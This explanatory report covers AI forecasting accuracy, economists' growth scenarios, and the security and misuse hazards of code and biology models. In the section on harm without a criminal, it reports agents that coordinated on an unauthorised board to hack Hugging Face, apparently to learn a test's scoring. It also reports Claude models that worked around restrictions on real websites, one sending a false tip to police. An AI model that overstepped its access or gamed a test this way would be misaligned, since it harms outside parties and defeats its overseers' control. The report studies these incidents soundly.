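On MATH, the contest problems described earlier, forecasters expected a score of 12.7%, but the record on the target date was 50.3%. On MMLU, the exam questions, they expected 57.1% and the record was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the range to which they had given a 90% probability. Their forecasts were much closer on two vision tests. For recognising actions in short videos, they expected 73.0% and the record was 75.3%. On the only robustness test, which used small pictures altered slightly to mislead the system, they expected 70.4% and the record was 66.6%, so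 progress was slower than forecast.

The size of the error on MATH was partly due to timing, because Google published Minerva on the day the forecasts came due. One day earlier, the record was still about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. When progress comes in jumps, a single expected score for a fixed date will be either too high or too low. A better forecast would have put most of the probability on little change and a good part of it on a large jump, but Hypermind's software did not let people enter a distribution with two peaks. One participant later said that this restriction had mattered, but conceded that the true result would probably still have been in the extreme tail of a freer forecast.

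Poor incentives might also explain the misses, since the prizes came to only about $20 per person for each question. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. The platform is also hard to blame, because Samotsvety used different software that did not restrict the shape of their forecast.

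Forecasters did better after they had seen Minerva. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023. The MATH record turned out to be 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU record was at the 66th. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. The Hypermind forecasters were roughly right about MATH but again greatly underestimated MMLU. Two benchmarks are too few to show that anyone had learned to forecast AI progress reliably, and Steinhardt found faults in his own reasoning, such as forgetting that later models would train on more data as well as being larger.

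### What machine-learning researchers expected

Researchers in the field made longer-range forecasts that same summer. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the research group AI Impacts asked people who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, when various things would happen. It accepted answers from 12 June to 3 August, so some people answered before Minerva appeared and others after. Almost all the questions came from a 2016 survey.

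One question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", roughly when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *2022 AI expert survey results* (Stein-Perlman, 2022), relaying results from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, gives the combined forecast as a 50% chance by 2059. That forecast left out answers to a similar question about when machines could fully automate human labour. In 2016 that wording had produced much later dates, although a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. A combined date can therefore depend on whether the question is about tasks or occupations.

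The expected date also moved quickly. Karger and colleagues cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Grace and colleagues published in 2024, with a median estimate of 2047 for AI that outperforms people at all tasks. That is twelve years earlier than the previous estimate of 2059. It is too early to know whether either date is right, but such a large shift between two surveys so close together suggests that a company or government that had planned around 2059 would have had little to rely on.

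### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They included specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate or pandemics, as well as superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments. Participants made forecasts, gave reasons and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on those questions.

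Both groups had underestimated AI. The institute's summary, Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, lists the probabilities they had given to what then happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
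| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasts for MATH would have been worse without Minerva. The record had just reached 50.3% when the superforecasters, in the tournament's first round, gave only about a 5% chance that it would exceed 55% in 2024. Many had evidently missed the news, and they raised their forecasts in the later round. At the Olympiad of July 2026, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42, after all of them had failed the hardest problem the year before.

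The four questions are far from independent, because one general improvement in language models raises all four scores. If they were independent, multiplying each group's probabilities would give the chance it had assigned to all four results together, which is about 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters, a ratio of 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. If a single surprise lies behind all four results, they are worth little more as evidence than one question, where the ratio is between two and four to one. The experts understood AI progress better, but we can't tell from four related results by how much.

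Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Yet the typical participant failed to beat two very simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, where such rules do well, but assuming no change would have been a terrible way to forecast MATH. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant's forecast, though still not clearly better than extending the trend.

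Both groups erred in the opposite direction on climate technology, overestimating progress. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected direct air capture to reach 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and experts expected 0.60 million, but it reached 0.01 million. One possible reason for the difference is that a laboratory can set a benchmark record by publishing a better model, while cheaper hydrogen requires somebody to finance and build plants. If so, forecasters who expect faster AI progress because of the MATH results should be cautious about expecting faster economic change too, since that also requires firms to invest and reorganise.

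### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The institute had hoped that the resolved questions would show whose views about the distant future deserve more trust. Specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters about long-run threats, above all from AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, hardly changed either group's views.

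The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the short-run questions with their estimate of the risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the scores did not show that either the more worried or the less worried participants were better forecasters.

The more pessimistic group did better on the four AI questions, which are arguably more relevant here than the one on hydrogen prices. A person who expected slow progress and was wrong has a reason to bring forward the date at which AI could become dangerous. But the probability of a catastrophe also depends on what people do with capable systems and whether they can control them, and an Olympiad medal is not evidence about either.

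The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### From scores to growth

All the resolved AI questions above concern scores and medals. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the American economy. Respondents spent eight hours on average on their answers. About 3% of the invited specialists completed the survey, and only two of the economists who did came from the group of famous economists. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and region made little difference.

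They described three states that AI might reach by the end of 2030, in order to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy. They counted an ability only if AI could use it as cheaply and reliably as people do today, even if no one had adopted it.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability | Median forecast of yearly growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
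| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; taxis without drivers wherever people can drive | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Better work than any freelance software engineer or paralegal; years of research in months or days; robots that help in any home or factory | 14.0% | 3.3% |

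In forecasts that did not assume a particular scenario, the median economist expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year, both for the rest of this decade and in the late 2040s. That is close to the growth of about 2.4% a year over the previous five years, though higher than most official and private forecasts, which are near 2%.

The table suggests that economists would expect roughly ordinary growth even if they were more confident that AI would advance quickly. Weighting the three growth rates by their probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as the overall forecast. Raising the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50%, and shrinking the other two in proportion, lifts the average only to 2.8%. Medians don't combine exactly like this, so the calculation is rough. Even an economist who was certain of rapid progress would expect only 3.3%.

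In the rapid scenario, the median economist forecast annual growth of 3.5% for the late 2040s. The economy of 2050 would be a quarter larger than in the overall forecast. Labour force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, would fall from 62.6% to 55%. The researchers attribute about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. These are large changes, but the United States has seen similar growth and participation before, and 3.5% is far below the 15% annual growth in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues.

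The economists' main reason was that AI would spread slowly, as electricity and computers did. Even in the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most tasks, the median economist expected generative AI to assist with only 24% of working hours in 2030. The economists also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and the time needed to build power plants and data centres.

The forecast effect on growth before 2030 may be small partly because of timing. The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, while the first growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029, when AI would still be developing those abilities. But timing can't explain the forecast for the late 2040s, when firms would have had some fifteen years to adopt the technology.

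### What economists disagree about

The economist Tom Cunningham reviewed published forecasts in 2025 and concluded, in a line quoted by Karger and colleagues, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, people who expect enormous growth and people who expect very little accept much the same economic reasoning, but differ because they imagine different AI systems. The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues fit this view well, since they differ mostly in their assumptions about AI.

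Karger and colleagues tested the claim by dividing up the variance of the forecasts, which is the usual measure of spread. For growth *Y* and scenario *S*, a standard formula says that

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *S*]).

The first term is the average spread of growth once the scenario is fixed. The second is the spread that arises because average growth differs between scenarios. Each term then divides again, into the uncertainty of individual economists, who gave a range as well as a best guess, and the disagreement among them. For growth up to 2030, the shares are:

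| | Economists' own uncertainty | Disagreement among economists |
|---|---|---|
| Growth within a given scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in the growth forecasts comes from each economist's own stated uncertainty. The economists also disagree with one another, and their disagreement about growth at a given level of AI ability is more than fifty times as large as their disagreement about the level of ability. They disagree much more about labour force participation in 2050. Disagreement about participation at a given level of ability accounts for 39.7% of the variance in those forecasts (upper right cell), but disagreement about ability still accounts for only 0.2%.

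That last figure reflects how little the economists' disagreement about AI would change their growth forecasts. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability below 7%, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, a 13-point gap between two economists' probabilities accounts for a difference of only 0.13 points between their growth forecasts. The standard deviation of the growth forecasts as a whole was 1.5 points.

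The 0.3% therefore depends on what these economists believe about the economy. Suppose the same people thought that rapid progress would bring growth of 15%, almost 13 points more than otherwise. The same disagreement about AI would then separate their growth forecasts by about 1.7 points, making it one of the most important things they disagreed about. So Karger and colleagues are right about a group in which hardly anyone expects explosive growth, but Cunningham may well be right about a debate that includes people who do.

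In this sample, at least, the AI specialists and the economists disagreed mostly about how much a given level of AI ability would affect economic growth. On average, the AI specialists gave moderate or rapid progress a 62% probability, and the economists gave it 61%. But when both groups assumed the rapid scenario, the AI specialists forecast growth of 5.3% in the late 2040s and the economists forecast 3.5%.

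### How much three scenarios can show

Each scenario covers a wide range of possible AI systems, and the method counts any disagreement within a scenario as disagreement about economics. The rapid scenario, for example, has a lower limit but no upper one, so one person may picture AI that barely meets the description while another pictures a system far beyond it. If they forecast growth of 3% and 8% for that reason, they disagree about AI, but the method includes the difference in the 16.1% attributed to economics. The scenarios also combine mental and physical work, so two people can choose the same one while expecting very different robots. Karger and colleagues acknowledged both problems but thought their effect was small, because participants who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

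The calculation also loses detail by treating slow and moderate progress as one case, because the survey collected ranges only for the rapid scenario and the overall forecast. This hides the survey's widest disagreement about AI, which was over the probability of the slow scenario. The middle half of the economists put it between 17% and 60%. A rough estimate suggests that including this disagreement would not overturn the result. Growth differs by 0.6 points between the two scenarios, and the probabilities typically vary by 30 points between economists, so the hidden disagreement would account for one or two per cent of the variance. That is several times the reported 0.3% but still far below 16.1%.

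Karger and colleagues suspected that their sample left out people with the most extreme views of rapid progress, which may matter more. They also capped growth at 10% in the combined distributions to keep outliers from dominating, although some of the AI specialists had forecast well above that. The survey also displayed past growth prominently, which may have drawn people's answers towards it. All three would make the forecasts closer to past growth than wider opinion is.

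In February 2026, a separate panel of experts gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the survey's participants had, but made similar economic forecasts. This combination fits the view that even very capable AI will change growth slowly. Nobody can test that view until the national accounts for 2029 appear, and even then a growth rate of 2.5% would be consistent with almost every forecast in the survey.

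## From ability to harm

Like economic growth, the harm from crime depends on more than what AI systems can do. For one kind of attack, the expected harm in a year is roughly

*H* = *n* × *p* × *s* × (1 − *d*) × *D*.

Here *n* is the number of attempts, *p* the chance that an attacker gets a working program, *s* the chance that the attacker manages everything else the attack requires, *d* the share of attacks that defences stop, and *D* the damage from each attack that gets through. A coding benchmark is weak evidence about *p*, because it tests the model alone and not a person using it, and it is no evidence about the other terms.

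The uplift also depends on what attackers could do without the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes a working program for some kind of fraud 60% of the time. Attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and complete the other steps 10% of the time, defences stop 80% of attacks, and each successful attack does $50,000 of damage. Expected harm is then *p* × $1 million a year, where *p* is the chance that an attacker has a working program (0.6 with the model).

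| Who attacks | *p* without the model | *p* with the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners with no other source of programs | 5% | 60% | $550,000 |
| Beginners who can download a program that works 55% of the time | 55% | 60% | $50,000 |
| Skilled programmers | 90% | 90% | None |

The model and its score are the same in every row. The other quantities can change as well. If easier programming doubled the number of beginners who try, harm in the first row would reach $1.2 million. If defenders used the same model and stopped 95% of attacks, harm in the second row would fall from $550,000 to $150,000, and the model would have made people safer.

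An average like this is a poor guide to rare attacks that could kill many people. Nobody can estimate *s* from experience when there have been only a few attempts, and a small error in *s* matters a great deal when *D* is enormous.

### The Codex hazard analysis

OpenAI had to judge these risks before it had any record of harm. Chen and colleagues published a summary of its analysis with Codex in 2021, and *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, July 2022) described the full method. Hazard analysis was developed for systems whose failure can kill people. Engineers list conditions that could lead to harm and rate each one by severity and probability. They usually know how such a system can fail, but nobody understood the failures of code models well, so Khlaaf and colleagues began by testing what Codex could do.

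Researchers gave Codex descriptions of increasingly complex programs, and a human expert judged the results. Codex handled two or three variables that depended on one another but struggled with four or more. It failed every time they asked for a program whose parts run simultaneously and have to coordinate. It worked best on problems that fit into a single function, and it was useful for the routine parts of building machine-learning models. Whether a program was right often depended on one important word in the description, so the researchers could not say with certainty how proficient Codex was.

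They defined four kinds of loss: direct harm to people, property or the environment; incitement or manipulation; discrimination; and errors of judgement with serious consequences. Severity runs from 1 (catastrophic, such as a death) to 4 (minor, with no lasting harm), and probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The two together determine what the company should do. They published three worked examples:

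| Hazard | First rating | Rating after controls |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody uses Codex to build parts of an aerospace or weapons system | 1E: acceptable with management review | 3E: acceptable with management review |
| Codex writes code that disadvantages a group of people | 2B: unacceptable, stop and fix | 2C: undesirable, senior managers decide |
| Codex continues faulty code with more faults | 2B: unacceptable, stop and fix | 2C: undesirable, senior managers decide |

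The researchers rated faulty code as a worse risk than weapons because they thought faulty code was probable and that Codex could not yet write anything beyond narrow, tightly specified programs. An ability test was useful for judging the weapons risk because a model that cannot do an essential part of a job gives attackers little help with it, whatever their intentions and however strong the defences.

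The ratings after controls are less convincing. Khlaaf and colleagues wrote that it was "still an open question" how much each control would reduce the risk. The controls for weapons limited how much people could use Codex and which helper functions it would write. With these controls, the severity rating went from 1 to the less severe 3, although one would expect them to make a weapon harder to build rather than less deadly. The recommended decision did not change.

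The researchers also estimated the probabilities by judgement, because they often had no data to calculate them from. They did not know the full range of what such models could do, and they recommended repeating the tests as the models changed. Ganguli and colleagues had warned in the same year that users find abilities a developer did not know about.

The coding agents of 2026 work on large programs for hours, so the reason for the E in the first row no longer applies. The hazard may still be improbable, because building a weapon also takes materials, engineers and testing. But a company now has to include those requirements in its estimate, because it can no longer assume that the model can't write the software.

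### Programs that work but are not secure

Faulty code was the easiest of the three hazards to study because it can cause harm without anyone intending a crime. In August 2021, while Copilot was still in a technical preview, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues gave it 89 incomplete programs to finish (*Asleep at the Keyboard?*, 2021). About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs contained a security weakness.

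Most of the test covered 18 of the 25 weaknesses that MITRE, an American non-profit, listed as most dangerous. One task was to convert random decimal numbers into text. Copilot's first suggestion reserved 32 characters for each number. Some numbers need more, and the program would then write into memory meant for something else. Copilot's first suggestion was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 cases in this part of the study.

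The 40% comes from situations that Pearce and colleagues chose, in which a simple solution could easily be insecure. Most everyday code offers fewer such opportunities, so the figure is not an estimate for Copilot's code in general. They did not check whether the programs worked or whether an attacker could exploit the weaknesses. They looked for only one weakness in each program and decided unclear cases in Copilot's favor, so the programs may have had faults that the study did not count. Nobody wrote the same programs without Copilot, so the study could not compare the security of Copilot's code with that of human-written code.

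In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 33 participants to use an assistant based on Codex and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web.

| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
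| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text with commas, in C | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks, but in a group of 14, each person accounts for seven percentage points. When the researchers combined the tasks and adjusted for experience and security training, the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.056). In the same analysis, they found no reliable difference on any single task after correcting for the number of tests. The study is therefore moderate evidence that Codex made people's code less secure, but it doesn't reliably show how much less.

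*Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites two other studies with milder results. In an experiment with C programs, Sandoval and colleagues found only 10% more security bugs among people who had an assistant. A 2023 replication of an earlier study found that 27.25% of assistants' suggestions were insecure, down from 36.54% in the original.

Perry and colleagues also found that, on every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among those who had the assistant, people who wrote secure answers trusted it less than people who wrote insecure ones. Misplaced confidence weakens review as a defence, because a programmer who believes that code is secure has less reason to have it checked. Most participants were students, but the researchers had told them that the problems were about security, so they may have been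 more careful than usual.

### Security of current coding agents

Coding agents have become much better at writing programs that work, but the security of those programs has improved more slowly. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took code that had once had a security flaw out of real projects and asked six agents to write it again. The instructions described what the code should do but didn't mention security. Depending on the agent, the new code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but it both worked and was secure in only 16.4% to 25.1% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest figure.

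One task was to write the part of a program that imports an archive of files. Kimi K3 wrote 207 lines of code, tested them itself, and passed all 14 of the benchmark's functional tests. The code failed all four security tests because it read uploaded files in a way that lets their contents trigger actions in the program. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe version of the same function. A firm that measured productivity by completed tasks would have counted all three solutions as equally good.

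Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure solutions from 24.7% to 46.2%, with almost no loss of functionality. Two other models gained 16 to 17 percentage points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only one. So part of the problem was that the agents did not use abilities they had. But most solutions were still insecure even with the added sentence.

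The agents did best on memory errors, where 34.3% of solutions were working and secure. A careful programmer avoids such errors without being told to, for example by checking that a list is long enough before reading from it. The agents almost never prevented the program from revealing information to the wrong people (0.7%). That requires knowing who is allowed to see what, which the instructions didn't state, and the agents had nobody to ask. A human programmer might also have failed without that information, but Wu and colleagues did not test human programmers.

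Wu and colleagues' results are not evidence that code has become less secure since Copilot's 40%, because the researchers chose flaws that had been especially complicated to repair and used far longer tasks than those of 2021. Some of them work for Alibaba, which makes one of the six models.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) allows a fairer comparison over time because 32 models released since 2024 were given the same 119 short tasks. In all seven model families, the newest version wrote more programs that both worked and were secure than the oldest did. But there were always some working programs that failed the security test. For the newest leading models, these made up between 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of all attempts.

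Google's models show why that gap can mislead. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, while the share of all programs that worked but were insecure hardly moved, from about 31% to 28%. Among working programs, the insecure share fell from about 44% to 30%, so someone who uses one of them is safer than before. But if people now use 50% more of these working programs, the total number of insecure ones in use is about the same as before.

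Upgrading to a newer model does not always improve security. The newest leading models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek were worse than earlier ones at guarding against inputs that tie up a computer's resources, because they used a more flexible way of searching text that attackers can abuse. A company that switches models therefore has to repeat its security tests.

The hazard in the last row of OpenAI's table has also persisted. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), every agent tested on C and C++ projects wrote secure code less often when the surrounding code was insecure than when it was secure. An agent working on an old, badly written program is therefore likely to do worse than its average score.

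### A trial with laboratory beginners

For biological weapons, the worry is that a model could give a beginner some of an expert's skill. Models were already doing very well on written tests of that skill. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on questions about solving problems in their own specialties.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scores carry over to laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that stood in for hazardous work. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so refusals by those filters cannot explain the result.

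Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Too few people succeeded for the trial to measure the effect precisely. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

The models seemed to help with parts of the work. People who had them succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. They also tended to get further before stopping. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one analysis and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore plausible, but the trial gives little evidence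 that the models of mid-2025 turned beginners into competent laboratory workers. The much weaker models of 2022 are even less likely to have done so.

The trial can't show how much a model helps a trained biologist, who may already have the practical skills that beginners lacked. It also doesn't cover newer models or people who have more than eight weeks.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the result. The median forecast was 12% success without models and 27% with them. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. These groups overestimated AI, whereas the forecasters who predicted benchmark scores in 2022 had underestimated it. Correcting for the 2022 error by assuming that AI always does better than expected would have made the wet lab forecasts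 even less accurate.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when they imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without. So they thought a fivefold rise in laboratory success would only a little more than double the risk.

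Arithmetic can reproduce that answer. If a share *x* of the risk comes from people like those in the trial, and that part of the risk grows fivefold while the rest stays the same, the total risk becomes (1 − *x*) + 5*x* times its old value. Setting this equal to 0.7/0.3 gives *x* = 1/3. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, for instance by doubting that success in the trial would carry over to a real attack. Their estimates, like those in the 2022 tournament, are opinions, and a year without an outbreak will give little evidence of whether they are right.

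### HAWK: a serious weakness with no victims

In July 2026 an AI model helped find a weakness that experts had missed, and nobody was harmed. The weakness was in HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which let people check that a message is authentic. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK as an experimental system designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard when, on 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on it.

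The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the main claim and withdrew the scheme from the standards process the next day. No system in everyday use depended on HAWK, so *D* was zero. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), an entry in its record of AI incidents, therefore classes the finding as a hazard rather than an incident.

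Finding the weakness early probably reduced future harm, because HAWK might otherwise have become a standard that many people relied on. A criminal who used the same ability against a signature scheme already in wide use could have done a lot of damage. The model's skill is the same in both cases, which differ in who used it, on what, and whether they told the designers.

The HAWK result is better evidence of ability than a benchmark score, since no answer existed for the model to remember. It still doesn't give a success rate, which would require knowing how many other schemes the model failed to break. Anthropic's other result that day was an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, describes the two results as very different in quality. We also don't know how much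 the model helped, because no similar team attempted the same problem without it, but it probably helped a lot, since HAWK had survived years of expert review.

### Harm without a criminal

In the formula at the start of this section, an attempt is something a person decides to make. That was reasonable for Codex, which only produced text that did nothing until somebody ran it. None of the hazards that Khlaaf and colleagues highlighted involved Codex breaking into a computer on its own.

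In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Two researchers from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research then spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe an attack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately used the board between 7 and 13 July.

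The investigators found that about 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test was scored. No person had asked them to attack Hugging Face. The number of attempts therefore depended on how many agents were running, their goals and what they could access, rather than on how many people wanted to do harm. One agent's idea could also spread to hundreds of others, so a company cannot treat the agents as independent risks.

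A high score on a hacking test would have shown that the agents could do this, but not that they would. The incident also does not show how often agents behave this way when working for customers. A scored test gives them a reason to cheat that ordinary work may not, though ordinary work also sets goals that an agent could reach by improper means. The investigators had little time on site, and OpenAI could redact their report, though they wrote that they had noted any redaction of information important to their conclusions.

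In October 2026, Anthropic reported milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

*Fortune* described one of these cases, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website. The model's access to a real website mattered more than its ability, because filling in a web form takes little skill. Haiku models are Anthropic's smallest, so a company that chose which models to watch by benchmark score would probably have overlooked this one.

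These events also make the economic comparison harder. A model's productivity gains begin when people start using it for work, but its harms can begin earlier, while the developer is still testing it, so measuring a dangerous ability is itself risky.

### Would economic change come first?

If AI transformed the economy before it became very dangerous, governments would have an obvious warning. In *Takeoff speeds* (February 2018), Christiano argued that this was likely. "Takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from being one useful technology among many to transforming the world. Christiano predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

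Economic output must grow by about 19% a year to double in four years. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, a rate at which it doubles in about 23 years. On Christiano's view, people would therefore live through years of unusually fast growth before the most powerful systems arrived.

Christiano's reason was that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He therefore expected somebody to build AI a little short of the most powerful kind first, and that weaker AI would already change the world. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

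In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo objected to measuring AI progress by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. He argued that the important event is the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to reduce the risk from AI, and that it could come before GDP growth speeds up. A system might be good enough at hacking, persuasion or research to give somebody great power while most firms are still working out how to use it.

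Large differences in ability can also produce only small differences in GDP. Imagine that AI makes half of the things people buy ten times cheaper and leaves the price of the other half unchanged. The same purchases then cost 55% as much, so people can afford 1.8 times as many. If the first half becomes 10,000 times cheaper instead, they can afford about twice as many. The second technology is a thousand times better at its half of the work, but measured output is only slightly higher because the unchanged price of the other half limits how much people can buy.

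One reader of Kokotajlo's post suggested watching share prices, since investors would try to anticipate future profits. Share prices can move years before output does, but they also rise when investors are wrong, so a boom would be an early but unreliable warning.

Events since then support Kokotajlo's view that GDP is a poor guide to when AI abilities should be taken seriously. By the summer of 2026, one AI model had helped break a signature scheme and hundreds of agents had broken into a company, while the American economy was still growing at an ordinary rate of 2% to 3% a year.

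HAWK and the July break-in do not refute Christiano's prediction, which concerned AI powerful enough to double world output in a year. No such system exists, and neither event was a catastrophe or a point of no return. Christiano's reasoning about weaker versions also fits the history of coding systems fairly well. Copilot completed lines of code years before agents could work alone for hours, and the length of software tasks that AI can complete grew through a series of models rather than in one leap. People did get a warning, but from tests, company records and incidents rather than from national output.

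Such warnings may not leave enough time. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarises a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by their economic value, to all of them. AI becomes clearly superhuman within another year. Progress in this model is continuous, as Christiano expected, but official statistics might still miss most of it. If the statistics were delayed by more than three years, as the firm revenue records available to Humlum and Vestergaard were, a government relying on them would see the 20% stage only after AI could do all jobs.
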